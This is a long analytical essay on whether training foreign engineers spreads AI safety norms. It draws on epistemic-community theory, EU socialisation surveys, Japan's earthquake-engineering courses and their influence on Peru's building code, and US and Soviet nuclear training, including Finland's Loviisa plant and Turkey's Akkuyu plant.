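# How the training of AI engineers abroad shapes which safety norms spread across countries

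## How training could carry safety norms, and how one would know

Exporter-run training in artificial intelligence (AI) consists of courses, certificates and work placements that the country or company supplying the technology designs or pays for, and that are open to foreign engineers and officials. Diplomats call much of it capacity building, a term that also covers advice and equipment that help a country use or govern a technology. Some attendees later build, buy or regulate AI systems at home. They bring back technical skills and may also bring back the exporter's ideas about safety.

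A safety norm is a shared expectation about which risks count, what tests a system must pass and when people may use it. Two exporters can agree on only part of a norm. Both might expect tests before release, while only one tests for frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, such as help for weapons makers or loss of human control. Norm diffusion is political scientists' term for the spread of a norm from one country or profession to another. Direct evidence that training spreads AI safety norms is thin. The question of whether training spreads norms also applies to earthquake engineering, nuclear power, military training and the academies of network-equipment companies, which have longer records.

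Suppose an engineer from a country that imports most of its AI spends a year on a course abroad. She learns there that developers must test a model for misuse before releasing it, by trying to make it help with a fraud or a cyberattack, and must hold it back if it does. This is a form of model evaluation, which means testing a model for abilities, faults or dangers before or after release. Three years later, she drafts procurement rules for a ministry that require suppliers to hand over the results of their misuse tests.

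When an engineer takes a course abroad and later writes a testing rule for her government, the rule alone is weak evidence that the course spread a norm, because she might have written the same rule without the course. She may have favored testing before she applied, and applied for that reason. She may have copied the clause from a template. Or her minister may have already wanted a testing rule and picked her because she would write one.

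### Experts who share more than a skill

*Introduction*, the political scientist Peter Haas's (1992) opening essay for a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, is the best-known account of how experts carry ideas into government. Haas called these groups of experts epistemic communities, which he defined as networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that field requires. Members of an epistemic community have four things in common. They share principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what would relieve it. They agree on how to tell a sound finding from a bad one. They also share a policy enterprise, a set of practices to which they apply their competence in the belief that people will be better off.

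The engineer and her former classmates might share the principled belief that a developer owes protection to people who never chose to use the model. Their causal belief would be that testing before release finds dangers that complaints after release would reveal too late. Their test of validity might be whether someone outside the company can reproduce a safety claim, and their policy enterprise would be to get testing into law and procurement.

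The definition of an epistemic community excludes most people who have taken a course. Members of a profession may share methods and causal beliefs without sharing any commitment about how policy should use them. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesians, or the followers of one school of development economics, can form an epistemic community. Interest groups are also excluded, because they share an aim but not a body of causal knowledge. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs, but did not expect this of a lobby. A company that teaches ten thousand people to run its software has therefore enlarged a profession, but has not necessarily created a group with a view on safety.

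Haas argues that uncertainty leads governments to listen to such groups. A minister facing a hole in the ozone layer needs a description of the physical process and of what different actions would do to it, which only specialists can supply. Guessing what other ministers intend matters less. Crises increase this need because they interrupt habit and can leave politicians unsure which allies or strategies would serve even their own careers. Experts can then explain what causes what, show how one problem affects another, help a state work out its interests, and draft the policy. Haas expected them to have even more influence where officials are regulating a subject for the first time and have no strong views of their own, as in many ministries now writing their first rules on AI.

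The effect of advice alone fades, but experts gain lasting influence by taking posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, where they decide which options reach the minister and which are rejected as unworkable. New fields create many such posts at once. Haas notes that 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. A respected qualification helps a specialist get a post, and the training behind it also affects what the specialist does there. Drawing largely on studies of American environmental officials, Haas observed that professionals' sympathy with their agency's mission depends partly on how much specialised training they have and in which field, not only on the post they hold.

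### Arms control as the model case

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience how one would start or how to prevent it. They depended on abstract models built by a community of American scientists and strategists. Several members had worked in wartime laboratories and military "summer studies", which served as a kind of apprenticeship for scientific advisers. The physicists and economists among them disagreed a good deal. Adler describes the community as several factions that shared some views and opposed the same rivals.

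The experts first worked out, in their own country, the idea that two hostile powers could make war less likely by agreeing to limit certain weapons. Members of their community reached the White House through bodies such as the President's Science Advisory Committee. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, traced his commitment to staff work on an official study of civil defence and deterrence, which persuaded him that no programme could protect the population in a global nuclear war. The American government then adopted the community's ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles.

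The AI case is fairly similar in one respect, since a government that has never lived through a catastrophe with an advanced model also has to rely on other people's theories of how one might happen. But Soviet officials met American ideas as negotiators for a rival power with its own experts and weapons, whereas an engineer on a scholarship meets them as a student, from a supplier her country may depend on. Western delegates at earlier talks had often expected to persuade the Soviet side by logical argument, and Moscow had its own strategic reasons for wanting a treaty. Adler's study shows that expert ideas can spread between hostile countries and end up in a binding treaty, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens.

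Later history gives some reason for caution. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on US–Russian nuclear cooperation, follows the same network of scientists and strategists into the 1990s, when it supported joint programmes on arms control and nonproliferation. Many of these programmes faltered after a promising start, which most accounts attribute to high politics and shifting national interests. The wider research is also limited. Two decades after Haas's essay, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that scholars had mostly kept to groups of scientists and to single case studies, and a single case in which experts got their way doesn't show how many comparable groups failed.

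### Four ways a norm can travel

Haas and Adler wrote about people who were already experts. Engineers take courses before they become experts, and a course can pass on a norm in at least four ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

The most obvious way training could carry safety norms is explicit teaching. A lecturer says that developers should test for misuse, explains why, and may include it on an exam. Researchers can easily document this teaching because syllabuses survive, but they can also easily overrate its influence, since a student can learn the right answer for the exam and think no more about it.

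Students also watch how their hosts behave. An engineer on a placement may see a team postpone a launch because a test went badly, or may see a manager approve the launch anyway, which can undo a term of lectures. *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) reports a similar experience among officials of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). There they learned that the formal hierarchy commanded only token respect, that work got done through informal networks, and how to get round the rules.

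Tools and default settings can spread a norm without persuading anyone. If the software that trainees learn on automatically runs misuse tests and blocks release until someone reviews the results, they will probably keep working that way at home, because changing the setup takes effort. But because the norm depends on the software rather than on anyone's convictions, it may disappear when the ministry changes supplier, and any risk that the exporter's tests omit will go unnoticed.

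Engineers may also stay in touch with people they met during training. One who has to draft a rule in a hurry may write to a former instructor and get back a model clause. Haas argued that national communities become transnational through this kind of informal communication, along with conferences, journals and joint research. He added that such ties give members moral support when their views are unpopular at home and make them less likely to recant. For an engineer who is the only person in her ministry worried about misuse, that support could matter more than anything the course taught her.

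Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, similarly separates three psychological mechanisms. In strategic calculation, people comply because they expect to benefit. In role playing, they do what their position seems to call for. In normative suasion, argument changes their minds. Any of these could operate along more than one route. An engineer might keep the default tests because a foreign customer demands them, because that is what competent engineers do, or because she has come to think them right. Only the last reason would likely lead her to defend the tests when they become expensive.

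### The case against

Politicians may choose advisers who already agree with them. If so, the engineer's foreign training only lent credibility to a decision her minister had already made. Haas took this objection seriously, reporting that studies of science policy had found that scientists had slight and passing influence at best. He also conceded that governments often adopt different policies based on the same evidence, as British and American regulators did when they assessed the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin.

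His answer was that leaders do not always know what they want. A minister facing real uncertainty may have no settled aim for an expert to serve, and experts given authority in a crisis can keep it after the crisis ends. Experts whom politicians bring in for political cover sometimes change a policy in ways the politicians never intended. These effects are possible but have to be shown case by case. Haas proposed comparing countries with and without an active expert community, and looking at policy before, during and after the community's activity. One would also need to identify credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out.

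More damaging evidence concerns socialisation, the process by which people come to hold a group's norms as their own through teaching, observation or membership. Hooghe studied the European Commission because socialisation should be easiest to find there. The Commission selects and promotes its own staff with little national interference, and its rules forbid officials to take instructions from any government. Hooghe surveyed its most senior permanent officials twice, receiving 105 replies in 1996 and 93 in 2002, and measured on a seven-point scale how far they thought European institutions, rather than member states, should be central to governing the European Union.

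Top officials were indeed more pro-European than the public or national elites, but their years in Brussels explained very little of the difference. With other factors held constant, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.014 points. At that rate, a neutral official would need seventy-one years to become mildly supranationalist. Having studied abroad, the nearest thing in the data to a foreign course, had no statistically significant effect either. Officials' home countries mattered most. Those from countries with federal constitutions, such as Germany and Belgium, found it natural to divide sovereignty between levels of government. Predicted scores were 3.8 and 5.7 for officials near opposite ends of Hooghe's federalism measure. *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe* (Beyers 2005) also challenged the assumption that long exposure shifts the loyalties of officials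 in the EU's Council, where national governments meet.

A six-week course might still change people even if years inside a powerful institution barely do, and several reasons for thinking so come from Hooghe's own results.

Age makes a large difference. Among the seventy-eight officials who joined before they turned thirty, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, so the same shift would take about thirteen years, with a 95% margin of roughly seven to seventy. The estimate for the whole group is no more certain. Its standard error is as large as the estimate itself, so the data are consistent with no effect or with one nearly three times as big. Hooghe also compared officials with different lengths of service rather than following individuals over time. Still, the pattern agrees with older research on political learning, and it suggests that a degree taken at twenty-two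 is more likely to change someone than a seminar for directors-general.

Home influence can also reinforce the foreign norm. In Hooghe's data, a federal upbringing was a reason for supporting Europe. Similarly, an engineer from a country that already requires strict testing of medicines and aircraft before use might see testing AI models as an obvious extension, while a colleague from a country without that practice might take the same course and not be persuaded. In that case, the course and the home tradition would both help explain the first engineer's view, and a study that looked at only one of them would misread the result.

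The content of the norm matters as well. Socialisation mattered most, relative to self-interest, to officials' views on the broad question of who should govern Europe. In 1996, at least, career interest explained far more of their views on whether national influence should affect appointments, which affected their own promotion. By analogy, "AI should be safe" ought to spread easily and "cancel this launch" with difficulty, because acting on the second means somebody misses a deadline or loses a contract. Surveys will tend to detect agreement with the first.

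Finally, Hooghe measured opinions on a subject about which educated Europeans already have views, whereas few engineers start a course with a settled view of how to test a language model. Norms built into software defaults can also spread without changing anyone's opinion.

### Four levels of evidence

A norm taught in the classroom can stop spreading at any point before it becomes law, so the evidence has to show how far it got. It helps to distinguish four levels.

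| Level | What would show it in the engineer's case | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | The syllabus covers testing for misuse and the exam gives marks for it | Whether she took it in |
| Believed | She endorses such tests after the course and did not before | Whether she would insist on them at a cost |
| Practised | Her team runs the tests and delays a release when one fails | Whether the reason is her training, a customer or a default setting |
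| Written into national rules | The procurement rules demand test results | Whether the rules would exist without her |

Evidence gets scarcer and harder to interpret further down the table. Anyone can read a syllabus or an exam blueprint, which lists an exam's subjects and their share of the marks. Studying beliefs requires surveys, like those researchers have conducted among Tunisian officers trained in the United States and France. Observing practice requires access to workplaces. National rules are public, but dozens of people and pressures shape them, so one trainee's influence is hard to isolate.

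A norm can also skip a level. The default setting produces practice without belief, and a government that copies a foreign law produces a rule that perhaps nobody in the country follows yet. We can therefore infer little about the other levels from strong evidence at one. Hooghe similarly argued that researchers have to ask people what they prefer, because behaviour does not reveal it.

### Who gets chosen

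Even a good survey of trainees can mislead, because trainees are not a random sample. A selection effect is a difference between trained and untrained people that existed before the training. In an invented example, a survey finds that 60% of engineers who took a course abroad endorse testing models before release, compared with 40% of engineers who stayed at home. The organisers had also surveyed the successful applicants before departure, and 55% of them already endorsed testing. The course may therefore account for only 5 points of the 20-point gap, since the other 15 existed before it began.

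Even the 5-point gain can be credited to the course only if opinion among the chosen engineers would otherwise have stayed the same. If support among those who stayed at home had risen from 35% to 40% over the same months, perhaps after a scandal in the news, the trained group would have gained no more than everyone else, and the best estimate of the effect would be zero. Comparing the two groups could also understate the effect, because returning engineers may persuade their colleagues and so raise support among the untrained.

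Selection can occur because people who like an institution's values are more likely to apply, or because the institution prefers applicants who share them. Hooghe found moderate evidence of the first at the Commission, where about a quarter of top officials said they had joined out of belief in European integration, but only weak evidence that the Commission preferred such applicants. She also described the data that would settle the matter, namely the views of people who could have applied but did not, and of applicants the institution rejected. Training programmes are well placed to collect such data because they receive more applications than they have places. A funder could survey everyone who applies, then survey them again two years later. Choosing among equally qualified applicants by lottery would improve the comparison.

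Correcting for selection shows only whether the course changed minds. A programme may change no one's opinion and still alter national rules if it picks engineers who already favour testing, gives them a prestigious certificate and introduces them to one another, because those engineers then get the posts that influence the rules. On Haas's account of influence, that would be a large effect. A survey of beliefs would miss it, and detecting it would require comparing the trainees' later careers with those of applicants who were turned down.

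## Earthquake engineers trained in Japan and the building codes of their home countries

Since 1960, Japan has trained foreign engineers to make buildings withstand earthquakes. The first students have had time to finish their careers, and some helped write their countries' building codes. Their careers show what can happen in the decades after training abroad, which nobody can yet observe for AI engineers.

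The training grew out of a 1960 world conference on earthquake engineering in Tokyo, which identified a need to teach young researchers from developing countries. The University of Tokyo held the first course later that year. The Japanese government then set up the International Institute of Seismology and Earthquake Engineering (IISEE) inside its Building Research Institute, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, supported the courses from 1963 to 1972. By March 2016, 1,714 people from 100 countries had completed the training, as Yokoi, Hurukawa and colleagues (2017) reported in *Capacity Building of International Institute of Seismology and Earthquake Engineering*. By September 2025, IISEE counted 2,082 people from 107 countries. Only 616 took the one-year course in earthquake engineering, which deals most directly with buildings. Most of the others studied earthquakes themselves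 or tsunamis.

The one-year course has about eight months of lectures and three of individual study. Trainees start with structural dynamics and soil mechanics, then move on to seismic codes and to assessing and strengthening existing buildings. They also watch structural tests in the laboratory and visit places damaged by earthquakes. In the Building Research Institute's *国際地震工学研修 60 年のあゆみ*, a history of the training's first sixty years, a former staff member recalls taking trainees to Osaka on 16 January 1995 for a class on inspecting damaged buildings. The Kobe earthquake struck nearby early the next morning. He set out in a van with about ten of them to see the damage, but turned back when the radio reported hundreds of deaths.

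IISEE's graduates come closer to Haas's idea of an epistemic community than people who have only learned to use a product. Yokoi and colleagues, who work at the institute, state the principled belief that no loss of life is acceptable and the causal belief that buildings are the main danger. Most victims in Kobe died when their own homes collapsed. Yokoi and colleagues favour making earthquake-resistant construction compulsory by law, which gives graduates a policy aim as well as a set of methods.

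### Who gets a place

Selection for the one-year courses starts about sixteen months before the first lecture. In June and July, Japanese embassies and the overseas offices of the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), the government's aid agency, ask other governments which courses they want. Japan's foreign ministry settles the list of courses and countries in October. JICA sends the official call in February, and in March and April each government recommends organisations and nominates individuals. Japan then makes the final choice.

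IISEE (2025) reported 17 participants from 24 applicants for 2025–26, so most of the selection happens earlier, when a ministry or research institute in the home country decides which of its staff to put forward. Trainees on the earthquake engineering course are mainly researchers and engineers from governments and universities, and many return to an employer that already advises on building rules or enforces them. According to the Building Research Institute, graduates include heads of building-standards departments.

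This arrangement places graduates where governments write building codes, but it also makes a selection effect likely. An engineer whom a public works ministry trusts enough to send abroad for a year might have joined its code committee without the training. Only seven applicants were unsuccessful for 2025–26, so comparing unsuccessful applicants with trainees would require combining many years of applications.

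Japan also encourages these requests. Since 2018, IISEE has sent staff to research institutes in countries likely to apply, where they explain the benefits of the course and invite applications. Japan has its own reasons for doing so, including the prestige, earthquake data and research partners that the Building Research Institute lists as benefits of its graduate network. The institute also presents the training as a contribution to a ministry plan for expanding Japanese infrastructure business overseas.

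### Peru: from a scholarship to the code committee

The best-documented case of training in Japan influencing a home country's building code is that of Julio Kuroiwa, a Peruvian engineer. *Fundación del CISMID y las enseñanzas del Prof. Julio Kuroiwa Horiuchi* (Delgado Pérez, 2026) reports that he went to Japan on a scholarship in 1961. He studied at the Building Research Institute and returned to Japan for further training in 1975–76. In Peru, he introduced the first earthquake engineering course at the National University of Engineering (JICA, 2020). Peruvian students could then learn the subject without going to Japan.

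In 1970 an earthquake killed about 70,000 people in Peru, and the University of Tokyo sent a mission. Kuroiwa worked with it on the country's first seismic microzoning, which maps how the danger varies between districts. The idea for a Peruvian research centre came from conversations with the mission, according to an obituary of Kuroiwa from the International Association for Earthquake Engineering. The Japan-Peru Center for Earthquake Engineering Research and Disaster Mitigation (CISMID) opened at Kuroiwa's university in 1986. Two of the Japanese engineers who worked with him on the project, Shin Okamoto and Makoto Watabe, each served as director of IISEE.

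Javier Piqué of CISMID was president of the committee for the *Technical Standard of Building E.030* (2003), the earthquake section of Peru's National Building Code, and Kuroiwa was its adviser. Piqué was still president for the 2018 edition, when CISMID had two representatives on the committee and Peru's professional body for engineers had four. The 2003 code came forty-two years after Kuroiwa's scholarship, so a study that followed trainees for five years would have missed most of his influence.

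His place on the committee does not show that the code would have been weaker without him. Peru already had seismic rules when CISMID opened in 1986. The Global Earthquake Model, an organisation that assesses earthquake risk, classes the country's 1970 code as low, its 1977 code as moderate and every version since 1997 as high. The 1997 improvement fits the claim that CISMID helped, but the 1977 one came before the centre existed. Kuroiwa had already trained in Japan by 1977, but the 1970 disaster was so large that it would have put pressure on any government to tighten its rules.

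### What was Japanese about the rules

Some of Peru's building code appears to come from the United States. A summary attached to a copy of the Peruvian Ministry of Housing, Construction and Sanitation's *Technical Building Standard E.030* (2003) describes its load factors as adaptations of American standards for concrete and steel. Load factors are the numbers by which designers multiply expected loads to add a safety margin. The summary is a second-hand source, but the borrowing is plausible because codes of this kind often draw on several countries.

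Other parts of Peru's code were local. In 1997 Peru adopted stricter limits on how far a building may move sideways, whereas its earlier limits had resembled those in other countries. After a later earthquake, Peruvian engineers found no damage in buildings that followed the new limits and widespread short-column failures in those that followed the old. These engineers were close to the code committee and so had an interest in the result, but their comparison suggests that Peru had gone beyond copying.

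Japan's contribution is easier to see in the people, the laboratory and the early microzoning than in any particular clause of a building code, perhaps partly because IISEE never taught only Japanese rules. Guvanch Annayev, an engineer from Turkmenistan who attended in 2012–13, remembered comparing the codes of Japan, the United States, Europe and his own country in class. Earlier lecturers included professors from California, Stanford and New Zealand. Graduates probably took home the expectation that engineers must design for earthquakes and check their designs by calculation and experiment, and their own committees could then choose the numbers. If AI courses work similarly, an exporter could influence who writes a country's testing rules and what those people think is worth testing, while the thresholds come from elsewhere.

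### Mexico, Romania and India

Mexico's National Center for Disaster Prevention (CENAPRED) is the other Latin American institution that IISEE usually presents as a success. Yokoi and colleagues describe both CENAPRED and CISMID as products of Japanese aid and training, and write that the two centres now "improve their building codes by themselves". They name no Mexican graduate and no change to a Mexican code, so their claim is much weaker evidence than the Peruvian committee lists. If the claim is right, Japan built up expertise that Mexicans can use to reach their own conclusions.

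Cristian Arion, a Romanian engineer, took the earthquake engineering course in Japan in 1998–99 and studied how local ground conditions amplify shaking. He is now an associate professor in Bucharest and belongs to the university team that drafts Romania's national codes for earthquakes, wind and snow. In a speech published by IISEE, he said Japanese know-how had played a crucial role in Romania's progress, but he did not say which Romanian rules, if any, came from Japan. Besides taking the course, he spent eight years on a Japanese aid project at his university, where he led technical experiments and helped introduce new ways of testing soil. Romania has since joined the European Union, whose members share a set of structural design standards, so its code writers have a European model to follow as well.

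Krishna Gopal Bhatia, who attended IISEE in 1969–70, sits on several committees that develop India's standards for earthquake-resistant structures and equipment. In his contribution to the sixty-year history, he wrote that a master's degree at the University of Roorkee had established his interest in the subject and that IISEE "nurtured" it. The course seems to have drawn someone already interested in the field and strengthened that interest. Ganzorig Erdene, Mongolia's first trainee in earthquake engineering, recalled that Mongolian universities had no curriculum for seismic design when he left for Japan in 1996. He is now a professor of engineering in Mongolia. A course abroad probably adds more when the home country has no tradition in the subject, although such a country may also have fewer people able to turn a graduate's advice into rules.

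### Evidence from the trainer

Nearly all of these accounts come from IISEE, its parent institute or JICA. The twenty-five graduates who wrote for the sixty-year history did so to congratulate their hosts, and they were just over 1% of those who had completed a course by then. Engineers who went home and changed nothing had less reason to write or be invited to.

IISEE evaluates itself every year, but only on the training itself. In the 2020 evaluation it gave itself 98%, the average of six figures: the shares of trainees who completed the course, attended lectures and reached the pass mark, and three ratings of how satisfactory or useful trainees found the training. An outside committee of three specialists endorsed the result. These figures are good evidence that IISEE taught its material and that trainees valued it, but they don't measure what graduates did at work or whether any building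 became safer.

Even a careful follow-up of graduates could not easily separate the effect of the courses from that of the other Japanese aid that came with them. Yokoi and colleagues call the courses and Japan's aid projects "two wheels of a chariot". Peru received resident Japanese experts, a laboratory with a reaction wall (a massive wall against which engineers push full-size structures until they crack) and, from 2010, another five-year research project. Kazakhstan received a digital network for recording strong shaking. Graduates from roughly a hundred countries took the courses, but the institutions that IISEE holds up as examples are mostly ones Japan worked with for years. A fairer test would look at countries that sent engineers but never had a large project, and nobody seems to have done that.

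### From a written code to a safe building

IISEE aims for "appropriate and properly applied construction codes", according to *International Institute of Seismology and Earthquake Engineering (IISEE), Japan*, a profile for the UN's World Conference on Disaster Risk Reduction. Proper application depends on inspectors, honest builders and owners who can afford the work, and a year of structural engineering gives a trainee little power over any of these. The Building Research Institute acknowledges that the lectures in its one-year course can't fully cover local building methods or weak code administration, and leaves such problems to individual study. A two-month course for Latin American engineers, which ran from 2014 to 2022, did include the legal control of construction.

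Peru's grades illustrate the difference between writing a code and enforcing it. The Global Earthquake Model rates the strength of each code and also gives its enforcement a letter grade, which was C in 1970 and 1977 and has been B since 1997. Assuming that an earlier letter means stricter enforcement, Peru's enforcement improved once and then stayed the same through the code revisions of 2003, 2016 and 2018. After the Pisco earthquake of August 2007, the UN Centre for Regional Development published the proceedings of a workshop on getting builders to apply the code more widely (UNCRD 2007). Kuroiwa and Piqué, who had helped to write the code, both spoke, as did a researcher from IISEE.

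Turkey has sent engineers to Japan's International Institute of Seismology and Earthquake Engineering since at least 1971 and has tightened its seismic code several times, yet the earthquakes of February 2023 killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. We cannot tell from the death toll how many collapsed buildings violated the code and how many predated its modern versions, but a better code alone would not have prevented either kind of collapse.

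The trainees' choice of subjects suggests that they recognize the need to assess and strengthen existing structures. Of the 85 engineers who took the one-year earthquake engineering course between 2010 and 2020, 33 chose assessing, monitoring or strengthening structures for their individual study, making it the most common subject, and 20 worked on design methods or risk. Bangladesh, which has hundreds of thousands of existing buildings to assess, sent 14 of the 85, including 12 from its public works ministry. Graduates there now have leading roles in preparing and applying national guidelines on assessment and retrofitting, alongside another Japanese research project.

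Nepal sent seven people to the course in Japan, and two of them, both from local government, were there when the 2015 earthquake hit their country. They went home to survey the damage, then studied how to strengthen buildings. They could learn which walls to reinforce, but somebody in Nepal still had to pay for the work and check that builders had done it. An AI testing rule would be similarly hard to enforce in a ministry where nobody has the time, access or skill to verify a supplier's results.

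## Nuclear engineers trained by the United States and Russia

On 14 March 1955, forty students from twenty countries started a course in reactor engineering at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre outside Chicago. The course was part of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer to help other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. The whole first class came from industry, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *International School focused on peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996), whereas Japan's earthquake courses drew many people who already advised on building rules. The Argonne students were therefore more likely to go home and build or run a reactor than to regulate one.

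The curriculum covered the design, construction and operation of research reactors, the principles of power reactor design, the chemistry and metallurgy of reactor materials, and the handling of irradiated materials. Argonne's summary doesn't list safety as a separate subject. Students must have learned some anyway, since nobody can teach the handling of irradiated materials without teaching shielding and exposure limits. Judging whether somebody else's reactor is safe enough to build is a different skill, and the American government planned to teach it separately. In *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering*, a paper for a 1958 conference in Geneva, the US Atomic Energy Commission listed "reactor hazards evaluation" among the further courses it would open to foreigners.

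By the end of 1957, about 300 foreigners from 43 countries had completed the Argonne course, along with about 85 Americans. A committee considered applicants' academic qualifications, work experience and professional interest, so many of those it chose were probably heading for nuclear careers already. When the school closed in 1965, 800 people had attended. Argonne's history does not record what they did after returning home, and some probably had little opportunity to work at a nuclear plant. A book review in E-International Relations says the United States was reluctant to supply nuclear power plants to Asian and African countries. If engineers had no plant to run, nobody can observe whether they would have applied their training, even if they remembered it.

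Argonne later taught safety as a separate subject. In 1976 the laboratory began a new series of courses with the US State Department and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards. Between 1980 and 1996 more than 2,100 people took courses there, on subjects that included nuclear safety and radiation protection.

### Soviet reactors and doubtful customers

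The Soviet Union supplied its allies with whole power plants. It signed its first agreements in 1956, with East Germany and Czechoslovakia. *Russia and CEE the nuclear chance that should not be missed* (Ubeev, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of Central and East European specialists learned to work with Soviet nuclear technology. As the title suggests, Ubeev favours more Russian nuclear business in the region, so the figure may be too high.

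In her 2011 chapter "Nuclear Colonization?", the historian of technology Sonja Schmid argued that Moscow tried to control its allies' nuclear programmes through reactor designs and the management structures that went with them. In her account, the attempt failed because the organisations that received the reactors differed from Soviet ones. Fridlund (2014), in his *Review of Gabrielle Hecht, ed. Entangled Geographies*, took the chapter to show that countries often seen as passive satellites exploited the superpowers' rivalry for their own ends.

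Some of the history in Högselius and Klüppelberg's *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (2024) fits Schmid's argument. Soviet agencies supplied the "nuclear island", meaning the reactor and its main cooling loop, while the customers made much of the remaining machinery and helped choose the sites. Energoproekt, the agency that planned Bulgaria's first plant, had started in 1948 as a designer of hydroelectric stations and brought its own experience to the work.

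Countries that bought Soviet reactors also had their own views on safety. The Soviet Union was selling the VVER-440, a reactor cooled by pressurised water, and the first version could not cope with a major break in the main cooling loop. East German planners knew this. They put their plant on the Baltic coast near Greifswald, mainly for the cooling water but apparently also to keep it away from densely populated areas. Any training that came with the reactors seems not to have persuaded them that the design was safe enough to put near a city. In 1975 a fire at the plant disrupted five of the six pumps that cooled one reactor, and the sixth kept running only because it happened to be drawing power from the neighbouring unit.

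### Loviisa

Finland was outside the Soviet bloc and had more freedom to act on its doubts. It preferred a Western reactor but bought two VVER-440s for its Loviisa plant under political pressure from Moscow. When detailed talks began in 1969, the Finnish delegation asked for a gas-tight steel containment, a shell that holds in radioactive material if the cooling system breaks. It also wanted all key components to meet the standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Soviet negotiators rejected both demands.

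The eventual deal reduced the Soviet Union to something like a subcontractor that delivered the reactor vessel and a few other key components. Imatran Voima, the Finnish state power company, redesigned the plant to meet Finnish requirements, managed the project and found other suppliers for the rest. Soviet engineers who came to the opening in 1977 were surprised to find their reactor inside a Western-style steel containment.

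The Finns had to work around the Soviet design in places. Sjoblom and Toivola, who worked at Finland's two nuclear plants, explained in the IAEA's *Bulletin* that six horizontal steam generators made the containment unusually wide, and that some components would not have survived an accident inside an ordinary one. Redesigning those components would have taken too long, so the Finns chose a containment with ice condensers, in which stored ice cools escaping steam and limits the pressure. Fortum's *History*, the present owner's account, describes the plant's safety, control and automation systems as Western. But according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, only most of the instruments and controls used Siemens technology, and the equipment for reactor trip, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, was Russian.

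Other customers noticed what Finland had done. East German officials met Finnish representatives at a trade fair in Basel in 1972 and heard that Wärtsilä, the company that built Loviisa's containment, might sell them one too. Czechoslovakia and Hungary were reportedly also interested. No sale followed, but Hungary, which was planning a plant at Paks, pressed Moscow for a more modern reactor. The result was the VVER-440/213. Its containment was weaker than a Western one, though Western experts recognised it as a clear improvement. From 1976 the Soviet Union adopted the new version at its own Kola and Rivne plants.

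Högselius and Klüppelberg write that the customers' interest appears to have convinced the Soviet Union that it had to improve the design to sell abroad. If they are right, a safety norm spread from the importers to the exporter through purchase negotiations rather than training courses. Common equipment probably helped. Engineers who worked on VVER reactors, from East Germany to Armenia, dealt more with one another than with colleagues who ran the other main Soviet type, so a change at one plant could interest all of them.

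Finland could not easily refuse the reactor, but it had access to Western suppliers and a company that could redesign the plant. A government buying AI could likewise require systems to pass its own tests before purchase, if it had people who could write the tests and another supplier to replace any system that failed.

### Two sets of teachers at Akkuyu

Turkey set up its first nuclear research centre in 1961 and then failed five times to get a power plant, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security for Nuclear Newcomers* (2023). In 2010 it signed an agreement with Russia, whose state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, is now building four VVER-1200 reactors at Akkuyu on the Mediterranean coast. Russian universities have trained many of the Turkish engineers who will work at the plant, while Western European organisations have helped to train the officials who inspect it.

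Eser's *Engineers take jobs at Turkey's first nuclear plant after trainings in Russia* describes a course of about six and a half years, with one year of Russian, three of general engineering and two and a half of nuclear energy. Turkish students have enrolled since 2011. They did internships at nuclear plants and attended some classes on the Chernobyl disaster. One graduate, Atahan Kisecik, said the training left no room for mistakes and that the most important instruction was not to take personal responsibility and commit an error. "It's all about the rules," he added. Another, Ülkü Savaş, now analyses the risk of accidents and leaks at Akkuyu.

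Kisecik's remark is the closest thing here to evidence of belief. It describes a real safety norm, since an operator who improvises in a control room can do great harm. But written procedures can be wrong, and then someone has to say so. A lecturer could use Chernobyl to teach either lesson, because the operators broke rules and the reactor's design had a dangerous flaw. Eser does not report which lesson the Russian classes stressed.

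Bıçakcı and Gücüyener Evren (2022), in *Thinking multiculturality in the age of hybrid threats*, worry about how readily staff at Akkuyu will question their superiors. They use an index of "power distance", which measures how far people with less power accept that others have more. Russia scores 93 and Turkey 66. In workplaces with a high score, they argue, subordinates tend not to criticise the boss, and managers don't consider feedback necessary. This is weak evidence about Akkuyu. The index began with a survey of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973, and a national average is a poor guide to engineers who have spent six years learning one another's language and procedures. The study also deals mainly with nuclear security (protection against theft and sabotage). It still gives a reason to measure whether a junior Turkish engineer would report a fault that a Russian manager preferred to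 ignore.

*Türkiye moves closer to shaping rules in nuclear sector* (Gider, 2026) reports that nearly 300 Turkish engineers had finished their courses by January 2026 and another 300 were due to follow. Anton Dedusenko, chair of the Akkuyu company's board, expected the graduates to begin training others in Turkey soon. Rosatom also has a commercial interest in education. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Russian Reactors Abroad Are a Tool of Soft Power* lists educational programmes among the activities that accompany Rosatom's exports and shape how people abroad see nuclear energy. The foundation is close to Germany's Green party, which has long opposed nuclear power.

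Staff at Turkey's nuclear regulator learned from different people. The European Commission's *Support to the Regulatory Authority of Turkey* describes a project that ran from November 2017 to February 2022 and cost the EU about €1.7 million. The contractor until January 2021 was Riskaudit, which the German nuclear safety organisation GRS ran jointly with its French counterpart, IRSN. GRS managed the project for the last year. Turkey moved regulation from its old atomic energy authority to a new independent body, the Nuclear Regulatory Authority (NDK), and this reorganisation and the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work several times.

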